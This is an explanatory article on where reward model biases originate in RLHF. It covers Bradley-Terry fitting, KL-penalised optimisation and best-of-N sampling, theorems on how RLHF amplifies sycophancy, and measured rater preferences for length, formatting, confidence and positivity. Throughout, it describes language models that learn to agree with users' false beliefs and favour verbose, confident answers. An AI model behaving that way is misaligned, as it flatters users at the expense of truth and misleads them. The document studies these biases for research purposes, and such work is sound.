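# Whether reward model biases come from human raters or from reward learning

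## How human choices become a reward signal

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to any answer to a prompt. To build one, developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the program until the chosen answers tend to get higher scores. They then use the scores to train or steer the language model that the public will use. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

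Developers train reward models on people's comparisons of answers because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. These models often rate an answer too highly for being long, using lists, sounding confident or agreeing with the user. Such properties are called *surface cues* because a reader can see them without checking whether the answer is right. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth) among the biases that preference data can pass on to a finished model. It is harder to establish where each bias starts. The people comparing answers may want these properties, or they may judge in haste, or fitting the reward model may amplify a faint pattern in their choices.

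### From two answers to a label

Suppose a user writes that her bread comes out dense, that she thinks the yeast is dead, and asks what to do. A language model writes by picking each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so a developer can get two different answers to the same question. Answer A agrees that the yeast is probably dead and gives six bulleted steps in 200 words. Answer B says in two sentences that the yeast is alive if the dough rose at all, and that the dough more likely rose for too short a time.

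A *rater*, a person who compares answers for the developer, reads both and picks A. The record of that pick is a *preference label*. The label is the same whether the rater liked the detail, the layout, the friendly agreement or the advice itself. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the reply to A or B before training.

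InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. The training set covered some 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from earlier versions of the model being trained. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any method for learning from their labels has to allow for disagreement.

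### From labels to scores

The usual method allows for it by treating each choice as a matter of probability. It rests on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

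The sigmoid (or logistic) function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a rater chooses A is 0.73, and with a lead of three points it is 0.95. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, so odds of 73 to 27 correspond to a difference of about one.

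Fitting the reward model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, so that the labels in the data set come out as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising a loss, a penalty that they compute for each label:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher. The table shows this for the bread question. Its last column is for a hypothetical case in which 100 raters compared the two answers and 73 chose A.

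| Lead of A over B in score | Predicted probability of choosing A | Loss if a rater chose A | Loss if a rater chose B | Average loss when 73 of 100 chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

A lead of one point gives the lowest average loss. A lead of three gives a higher loss than no lead at all, because the loss is large for each of the 27 raters who chose B. In general, if a share p of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of their choices. With enough labels for every pair, and scores free to take any value, the loss by itself therefore pulls the reward model towards the strength of preference that the raters showed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its theory on this ideal case, which also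 requires that one fixed score per answer account for all the choices.

In practice, fitting falls short of this ideal. A data set often contains only one label for a given pair, and for a single label the loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, from 0.31 at one point to 0.05 at three and under 0.01 at five. The lead is held down because the same parameters also have to score every other pair, and because developers stop training early. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, which is learning the accidents of the training examples along with the pattern. But when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, each answer appeared in several pairs and the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together instead.

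The reward model is built from a language model, called its *backbone*, that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs one number. The InstructGPT team started with a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on answers written by their contractors. Because of this earlier training, a reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of prompts can score an answer about bread even if no rater has ever labelled one.

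### From scores to answers

The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N* sampling, which needs no further training. A developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A result of Shapira and colleagues implies that, leaving ties aside, best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

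The alternative is to change the language model itself. In this role it is the *policy*: developers let it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If they did only this, the policy could wander off into odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment and has seen labels for a limited range of answers. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

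$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average score of the policy's answers} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model}).$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. InstructGPT used such a penalty, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still presents the penalised objective as part of the standard pipeline.

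The objective has an exact solution, which training algorithms approximate. The odds of A against B under the new policy are the old odds multiplied by e raised to the power (r(A) − r(B))/β. Suppose the starting model produces the two bread answers equally often and A's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the policy gives A in 73% of the cases where it gives either answer, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β = 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β = 0.1 the odds of A against B are about 22,000 to 1. The reward model is identical in all three cases, so a developer cannot measure its bias from the finished policy alone, because the policy also depends on how strongly it was optimised.

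In 2026, learned reward models are one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically against a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. For open-ended tasks, many now use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, treats them as a way to supplement automatic checks as well as to replace them where none exist. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with global and code-based scores.

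Reward models fitted to preferences remain useful for style and general helpfulness, which are hard to put into a test or a checklist. Lambert describes the last training stage of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as combining automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for everything else. The preference labels no longer have to come from humans, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists the usual source as human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

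### Where a bias can enter

Between the bread question and the finished policy there are six places where a lean towards long, bulleted or agreeable answers could get in.

1. It may lie in the *rater's wishes*. Some people want six steps and would still want them after a day's thought.
2. The *rating conditions* can produce it. A rater who has never baked, or who has forty more pairs to get through, may go by the look of an answer because checking the content would take too much time, effort or knowledge. This is an *annotation shortcut*.
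3. So can the *choice of answer pairs*. Raters choose only between the answers in front of them, and if the sampled answers that run longer also tend to be better informed, length will go together with being chosen even when no rater cares about length. Statisticians call such a link *confounding*.
4. The *backbone* may bring it along. Pretraining could have tied confident or neatly formatted text to quality before developers add the first label.
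5. The *fitting of the reward model* may introduce or strengthen it. Many different scoring rules agree with a finite set of labels, and a rule that leans on length is easier to find than one that depends on knowing about yeast.
6. *Later optimisation*, by best-of-N or by training the policy, can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in what users see. It leaves the scores of a fixed reward model as they were. Shapira and colleagues hold that this step can enlarge a bias but cannot create one, so that the source has to lie in the reward.

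### Three claims about the origin

Most of the disagreement is about what happens before that last step, and three claims dominate it.

One view is that raters favour the cue and the reward model learns this preference from their labels. Shapira and colleagues take this view of sycophancy, which they regard as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling.

Raters take shortcuts, relying on cues they would not defend if asked, because they lack the time or knowledge to judge the content. Lambert raises this possibility when he asks how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

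Reward learning turns a slight preference for a cue in the labels into a much stronger one in the fitted scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Long Way to Go* that this happens with length, and attribute it mostly to reward models that an imbalance in the preference data can easily sway.

These claims are partly compatible. The shortcut claim is about how the labels become biased, while the copying and amplification claims are about what reward learning does with that bias, so a reward model could copy a shortcut faithfully or exaggerate it. The explanation could also differ from cue to cue.

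The origin of a reward model's bias matters because each origin calls for a different fix. If raters really prefer longer answers, more labels of the same kind will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly, and the developer has to decide whether it should count. If raters are taking shortcuts, the developer should pay for more time per comparison or for raters who know the subject. If reward model training exaggerates a slight preference, paying raters more won't correct the exaggeration, and the developer would have to change the training procedure or adjust the scores.

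## What it means to copy, amplify or introduce a bias

Determining whether a reward model copied or amplified its raters' preference requires measuring that preference in both the labels and the model's scores, using the same unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that unit is the log-odds of a rater's choice.

### The same preference in labels and in scores

The *label tilt* is the log-odds that raters choose the answer with more of a cue, such as length, when the answers are otherwise equal. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time in such pairs, the label tilt for length is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. The tilt would be zero if raters had no preference about length, and negative if they preferred shorter answers.

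The *label association* is a cruder measure. It is how often raters choose the answer with more of the cue, regardless of how else the two answers differ. If half the pairs in a data set are like those above, and in the other half the longer answer is also more accurate and wins 80% of the time, the longer answer wins 70% of all comparisons. Using that figure as the benchmark for a reward model would mix the raters' preference for length with their preference for accuracy.

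The *reward gap* is the difference in score that a cue earns from the reward model when other qualities are equal. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is a tilt of 0.405. If the reward model scores the longer answer 0.405 higher, it is *copying*, because the gap matches the tilt. A gap of 1.386 would correspond to raters choosing the longer answer 80% of the time. This is *amplification*, because the gap has the same sign as the tilt but is larger. An *introduced bias* is a gap where the tilt is zero or has the opposite sign, so the same gap of 0.405 would be an introduced bias if raters were indifferent to length. If the gap falls short of the tilt, training has muted the preference.

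### Why counting wins misleads

Counting how often the reward model scores the longer answer higher is a misleading way to test whether it amplifies the raters' preference for length. A model that copies the preference exactly gives the longer answer an extra 0.405 in every one of these pairs, so it ranks the longer answer first in 100% of them, even though the raters chose it in only 60%. A model that had reduced the preference to 0.1 would also reach 100%.

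| Reward gap for length | Compared with a tilt of 0.405 | Predicted share of raters choosing the longer answer | Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | Share of long answers after optimisation at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | muted | 52.5% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.405 | copied | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| 1.386 | amplified | 80% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column concerns the policy and comes up below. In real data the count stays under 100% because differences in quality often outweigh the gap for length, but the distortion remains.

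This amplification comes from turning a probability into a yes or a no, and it affects people's verdicts as well as a model's. If three raters vote on each pair, the majority picks the longer answer 64.8% of the time. With 101 raters, the figure is about 98%. A developer who trains on the majority votes of three raters would, in the ideal case, get a gap of 0.61. That is 50% larger than the gap from individual raters' votes, and all of the increase happens before training begins. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent deployments reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote before fitting the reward model.

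Researchers who study classifiers encountered the same problem earlier. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, count a model as amplifying a bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups more often than the training data would suggest. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can amplify bias by a measure of this kind. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found a real-world case in a commercial file of American voters, whose vendor labels each person with their most likely race. The labels undercounted African-American voters in North Carolina by 28.2%. Dong and colleagues attributed 16.3 points of this to inaccurate probabilities and 11.9 to picking the most likely label. Drawing each label at random according to the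 probabilities would remove the 11.9 points but make individual labels somewhat less accurate.

But counting only a model's top predictions may not fully explain an apparent amplification. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) tested a model that labels activities in images and the people doing them, using limits on how far the predicted gender balance could differ from the training data. The model's top predictions broke 173 of these limits, and its underlying probabilities still broke 109.

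For a reward model, then, the fair comparison is between individual labels and either the average predicted probability or the gap in log-odds. Both must be calculated from the raw scores. Rescaling the scores, for example to a standard deviation of one, changes the gap without changing the rankings.

### Amplification in the policy

Optimisation multiplies the gap by the optimisation strength s, which is 1/β in the penalised objective. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, then at s = 5 a gap of 0.405 becomes log-odds of 2.03, and about 88% of the policy's answers are long. With a gap of 1.386, the share is about 99.9%. Users would find both policies long-winded, though only one of the reward models amplified a bias.

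A strength of 5 is mild compared with the usual range of 10 to 100, which corresponds to the β values of 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. At a strength of 10, the copied 60% preference yields 98% long answers, and they calculate that an 80% preference yields 99.9999%. The size of the reward gap has no effect on best-of-N. If a model's answers differ only in length and half are long, keeping the best of four returns a long one 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 1.386.

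Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy can amplify a bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and developers maximise the reward with no penalty for departing from the starting model, the policy gives that answer every time. Adding the penalty reduces this effect but makes the result depend on the starting model. If 60% of raters prefer long answers and s = 1, the policy gives long answers 60% of the time only if the starting model gave them 50% of the time. If the starting model gave them 70% of the time, the policy gives them 78% of the time. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues therefore both change the penalty, by adding or separating out a term that favours varied output.

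Whether the overshoot is a fault depends on why the other 40% of raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues note that if the disagreement comes from random error, leaning towards the majority removes noise. If those raters' choices reflected real preferences, the policy fails to represent them.

"Amplification" therefore refers to two separate events, and researchers do not always make clear which one they mean. In the title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, "amplifies" refers to the policy. Shapira and colleagues claim that the reward model copies the bias.

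### The copying claim in exact form

Their setting is a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Some possible answers agree with the belief and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which they call mixed pairs, can move one group's scores relative to the other's. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* summarises what raters do with them:

$$B = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \log \frac{P(\text{rater chooses the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{rater chooses the correcting answer})}.$$

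The average is over pairs of answers drawn from the starting model, one agreeing and one correcting. For the reward model, the corresponding measure is the mean reward gap, Δ, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones.

Theorem 4 covers reward models that are *well specified*, meaning that some fixed set of scores, one per answer, reproduces all the raters' choice probabilities. In that case, Δ is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof gives the stronger result that Δ = B, which is copying in the strict sense. The two are equal because, when the fit is ideal, each difference in score equals the log-odds for that pair, and the average of the differences is the difference of the averages.

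B is not quite a label tilt, because it also reflects accuracy when the agreeing answers are wrong and the correcting answers are right. Suppose raters give agreement a weight of 0.4 and accuracy a weight of 1.0. Then B is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. A reward model that copied these weights would score the correcting answers higher on this prompt, even though it had also copied the raters' preference for agreement.

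Nor does a positive gap follow from the fact that raters mostly choose the agreeing answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.595, so

$$B = 0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.095.$$

The few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly reject the agreeing response outweigh the many in which they slightly prefer it. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often raters favour agreement, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. Someone who counted wins here would find that raters lean towards agreement and the reward model leans against it, and would wrongly conclude that the model had introduced a bias, even though it had copied the raters' preferences exactly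 on every pair.

Real choices may not fit any fixed set of scores. In a four-answer counterexample from the same paper, raters prefer an agreeing answer to one correction 98% of the time, that correction to a second one 94% of the time, and the second correction to the agreeing answer 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which scores cannot reproduce, so the best fit is a compromise. In this example, B is 0.316 and the reward gap is −0.066.

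Pooling choices from people who want different things can also produce a pattern that no single set of scores reproduces. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry fitting then orders answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters choose an answer over the other candidates. The order still comes from the raters, but it also depends on which candidates the developer sampled. As a result, adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores of the others, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes.

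Theorem 5 limits how far a misfit can push the gap below the bias in the labels:

$$\Delta \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. If B is 0.405 and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the gap is certain to be positive as long as the average error is below 3.6 percentage points. If some probabilities go as low as 1%, that limit falls to 0.4 points. The same reasoning shows that the gap is at most B plus the error term. At the 3.6-point limit, the gap could therefore be anywhere between zero and twice B, so a reward model could meet the conditions of Theorem 5 and still double its raters' bias.

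### From the gap to the policy's behaviour

For the policy, the relevant result is Theorem 1. Let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let r be its score. Then

$$\text{share after} - \text{share before} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{s r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s r}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common when it goes together with high values of e^{sr}, the exponentiated reward. In the length example at s = 5, with short answers scored at zero, e^{sr} is 7.6 for long answers and 1 for short ones. The formula gives a rise of 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

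The change also depends on how common the behaviour is at the start. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost never agrees with a false belief, optimisation has little agreement to amplify. A low starting rate protects less as s, the optimisation strength, grows. With the same gap of 0.405, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time reaches 7% at s = 5 and 37% at s = 10.

When optimisation is weak, the sign of Δ determines the direction of change, which is why they build their theory around it. At practical strengths, the change can go against that sign. In the example with the fawning tenth answer, Δ is −0.095, so very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. But as optimisation strengthens, the policy soon stops producing the answers that lose badly and keeps the agreeable ones that narrowly win. Agreement rises once s passes about 0.1, and at s = 5 a policy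 that began by agreeing 50% of the time agrees 87% of the time. Their own example goes the other way, with a few very high-scoring corrections turning a drift towards agreement into a drift away from it.

### What the experiments measured

To see how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took questions from public factual datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure of it, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the answers. These models had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

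On most prompts, the reward models gave correcting answers a higher average score than agreeing ones. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a rate that was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, agreement with the user's error rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the others, as predicted. The opposite result would have been surprising, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but the test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

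The measured gaps only approximate a reward gap in the strict sense. The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in length, warmth or hedging as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

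A larger difficulty is that the experiments contain no human labels. The reward models would show a positive gap on a third of prompts if raters favoured agreement on those prompts and the models copied them, if raters only slightly favoured agreement and training amplified that preference, or if raters preferred the corrections and the models learned the reverse. Theorem 4 rules out the last two explanations only by assuming unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score, and real reward models meet neither assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a preference that every rater shares. The conclusion that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences therefore depends on Theorem 4's assumptions, as does the conjecture that the bias is strongest where users rate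 their own conversations.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that bias from a different source, the strain raters are under while they work, passes from labels to reward to policy in a similar way. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data, so it adds no empirical support for the mechanism. A direct test would have human raters compare the same answers. The 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt form 4,096 mixed pairs, and individual labels on even a sample of them would give an estimate of B to compare with Δ.

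## Length, style, confidence and agreement in human labels

Human labels already lean towards long, formatted and confident answers before anyone trains a reward model on them. Most of the published figures are label associations, not label tilts. The labels come from paid raters, volunteers trying out chatbots, and website readers who clicked an upvote, and these groups had quite different reasons for choosing.

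### Who gave the labels

Paid raters work for a developer or a research team, usually following written instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (2022) contains labels from paid raters. For MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers. PRISM recruited crowdworkers in late 2023 for geographic and demographic diversity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes how they scored up to four models' answers to a prompt on a scale from 1 to 100, and how researchers turn those scores into pairs. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction as PRISM, to start conversations about values.

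The volunteers are visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. They type their own prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Nobody trains them or checks their work.

Researchers also take pairs of answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange and treat the one with more upvotes as the chosen answer. People wrote these answers, and a voter may have read only one of the two.

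Researchers report the associations in different units. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) states a rule for choosing between answers and counts how many labels the rule reproduces. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) has a language model pick the answer in each pair with more of a trait. Its "strength" is the number of pairs that answer wins minus the number it loses, divided by the total number of pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an answer's chance of winning rises when it has more of a feature than its rival rather than less, at equal length. The Arena team reports regression coefficients in log-odds.

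The last column of the table shows each value as the share of comparisons won by the answer with more of the cue. Converting strengths requires assuming that the language model picked an answer in every pair, and converting win-rate changes requires assuming that a feature helps the first answer as much as the second.

| Cue | Data set and labellers | Measure | Value | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
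| Length | MultiPref, paid experts | Strength of "more verbose" | 0.30 and 0.32 | 65–66% |
| Length | MultiPref, paid non-experts | Strength of "more verbose" | 0.37 in both samples | 68.5% |
| Length | PRISM, paid crowdworkers | Labels reproduced by a length rule | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Length | Arena, volunteers | Labels reproduced by a length rule | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Length | Arena, volunteers | Strength of "more verbose" | 0.16 | 58% |
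| Length | Arena, volunteers | Coefficient with formatting and model held equal | 0.249 | 56% |
| Length | Stack Exchange, upvotes | Labels reproduced by choosing the longer answer | slightly over half | slightly over half |
| Formatting | MultiPref, paid experts and non-experts | Strength of "more structured formatting" | 0.22 to 0.26 | 61–63% |
| Formatting | Community Alignment, paid raters | Win-rate change for paragraphs instead of bullets | −48 points | 26% |
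| Formatting | Arena, volunteers | Win-rate change for headings, lists and bold | +19 points | about 60% |
| Formatting | Arena, volunteers | Coefficients for lists, headers and bold, with length and model held equal | 0.031, 0.024, 0.019 | 50–51% each |
| Confidence | HH-RLHF, paid raters | Win-rate change for uncertainty or deflection | −14 points | 43% |
| Confidence | PRISM, paid crowdworkers | Win-rate change for definitive opinions | −8 points | 46% |
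| Confidence | Arena, volunteers | Strength of "more confident statements" | 0.10 | 55% |
| Confidence | Reddit, upvotes | Win-rate change for a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 54% |
| Positivity | Community Alignment, paid raters | Win-rate change for optimism without critique | +12 points | 56% |
| Positivity | Arena, volunteers | Very positive against neutral tone, nothing held equal | 63.7% | 63.7% |

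### Length

The figures of 57.1% for Arena and 57.7% for PRISM have been cited as the score of a rule that prefers the longer answer, for example in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). In the original source, a language model applied a rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" in 5,115 Arena pairs and 7,490 PRISM pairs. The figures therefore depend on a model's judgment of excess length, not on a word count. The difference is probably small in practice. The model picked an answer in about 97% of pairs, and nearly every pair is unlikely to have contained an overlong answer, so the model was probably often just picking the longer one.

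In log-odds, the two figures are 0.29 and 0.31. Neither is a label tilt, since the longer answers may also have been better.

Findeis and colleagues found almost the same result in a different sample, 10,000 English conversations that Arena collected between June and August 2024. More verbose answers won 16 more comparisons per hundred than they lost. The margin for the rule in *Inverse Constitutional AI* was 14 per hundred.

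MultiPref shows an association about twice as strong, so paying raters evidently doesn't remove it. Because experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, the gap between them, about three percentage points, must come from the raters. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler heuristics. Experts may also notice more errors, which would sometimes count against the longer answer.

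Saito and colleagues (2023) found a positive correlation between length and preference in HH-RLHF, according to Lamparth and colleagues. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was chosen only slightly more often than the shorter one in WebGPT, where paid annotators compared answers to open-ended questions, and in a set of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes.

### Separating style from the model in Arena votes

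Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to its votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. A model that writes long answers can climb this ranking because users like length or because the model is good. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site, tries to separate the two by adding style to the regression:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

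Here β is the strength of each model, z_k is the difference between the two answers on style feature k, and γ_k is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

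Length had a coefficient of 0.249, much larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). If the normalisation makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. One standard deviation more of lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

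The formatting coefficients are larger when the regression omits length, at 0.111 for lists, 0.056 for bold and 0.044 for headers. Omitting formatting raises the length coefficient only slightly, to 0.267. Much of the apparent preference for lists in these votes is therefore associated with the greater length of answers that contain them.

Even small coefficients reordered the leaderboard, because many models had close scores. Five shared sixth place before the adjustment. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Its low rank had been mostly due to plain formatting, since controlling for formatting alone moved it to eighth, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th. The top two models kept their places.

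LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, and the length coefficient would include some of the effect of the better quality. Estimating a separate strength for each model controls for differences in average quality between models, but not for differences in quality among one model's answers. The length coefficient of 0.249 is therefore closer than a simple count of wins to measuring the labels' tilt toward length, but it can still include some effect of quality.

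LMArena's April 2025 update, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and the answer's tone, which a language model classified from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient was 0.238, almost unchanged after eight months. Emojis made practically no difference. The coefficients were small for very positive (0.029), positive (0.015), neutral (−0.026) and negative (−0.043) tones.

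The effect of tone looks much larger in the same update's raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user has asked to be insulted. Raw win rates by tone therefore combine a preference for cheerfulness with a preference for answers that do what the user asked.

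Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings under the new controls. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental version, which had competed on Arena, with the version Meta released to the public. The Arena version was more verbose in almost every pair (strength 0.97) and more enthusiastic nearly as often (0.95).

### Finding cues without naming them first

The studies above test cues that researchers already suspected. Movva and colleagues instead used a program to search for cues in seven data sets. For each pair of answers, the program turns both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active components, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference for each data set. On average, about four of the 32 are active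 per pair.

A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results do not match the component. They then run a logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices, holding the difference in word count constant. They remove questions that have an objectively correct answer, because correctness might be the main influence on raters' choices for those questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

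One check used written reasons that the program never saw, in which Community Alignment annotators explained their choices. In 60% of cases, the reason matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for inactive features. The match is far from complete, but people often explain their choices briefly or unreliably.

Formatting predicted choices across the data sets more strongly than in LMSYS's Arena regression. In Arena votes, an answer with headings, lists and bold text gained 19 points at equal length, whereas LMSYS found coefficients close to zero. The most likely reason is that Movva and colleagues do not control for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models also format more, the estimated effect of formatting includes some of the effect of those models' other merits. The two analyses also use different prompts, and a single feature for heavy formatting may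 capture more than separate counts of lists and headers.

In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in the table. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs, and the annotators disagreed more about this feature than about any other.

A data set can only show preferences about things that differ within its pairs. If every pair contained two equally confident answers, for example, the labels could not show whether raters like confidence. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, but PRISM drew answers from 21 models and Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. PRISM's pairs therefore differ in tone, style and whether the model engages at all, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and advice.

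### Confidence

Human raters respond differently to answers that sound sure of a fact, take sides in a controversy or decline to answer. On Arena, making more confident statements has a strength of 0.10, and acknowledging more limitations or uncertainty has a strength of −0.05. Neither figure controls for length.

Paid raters in HH-RLHF disfavored answers that express uncertainty or deflect, which lost 14 points at equal length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) also found that human raters in preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues connect their own result to the same study, which found that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

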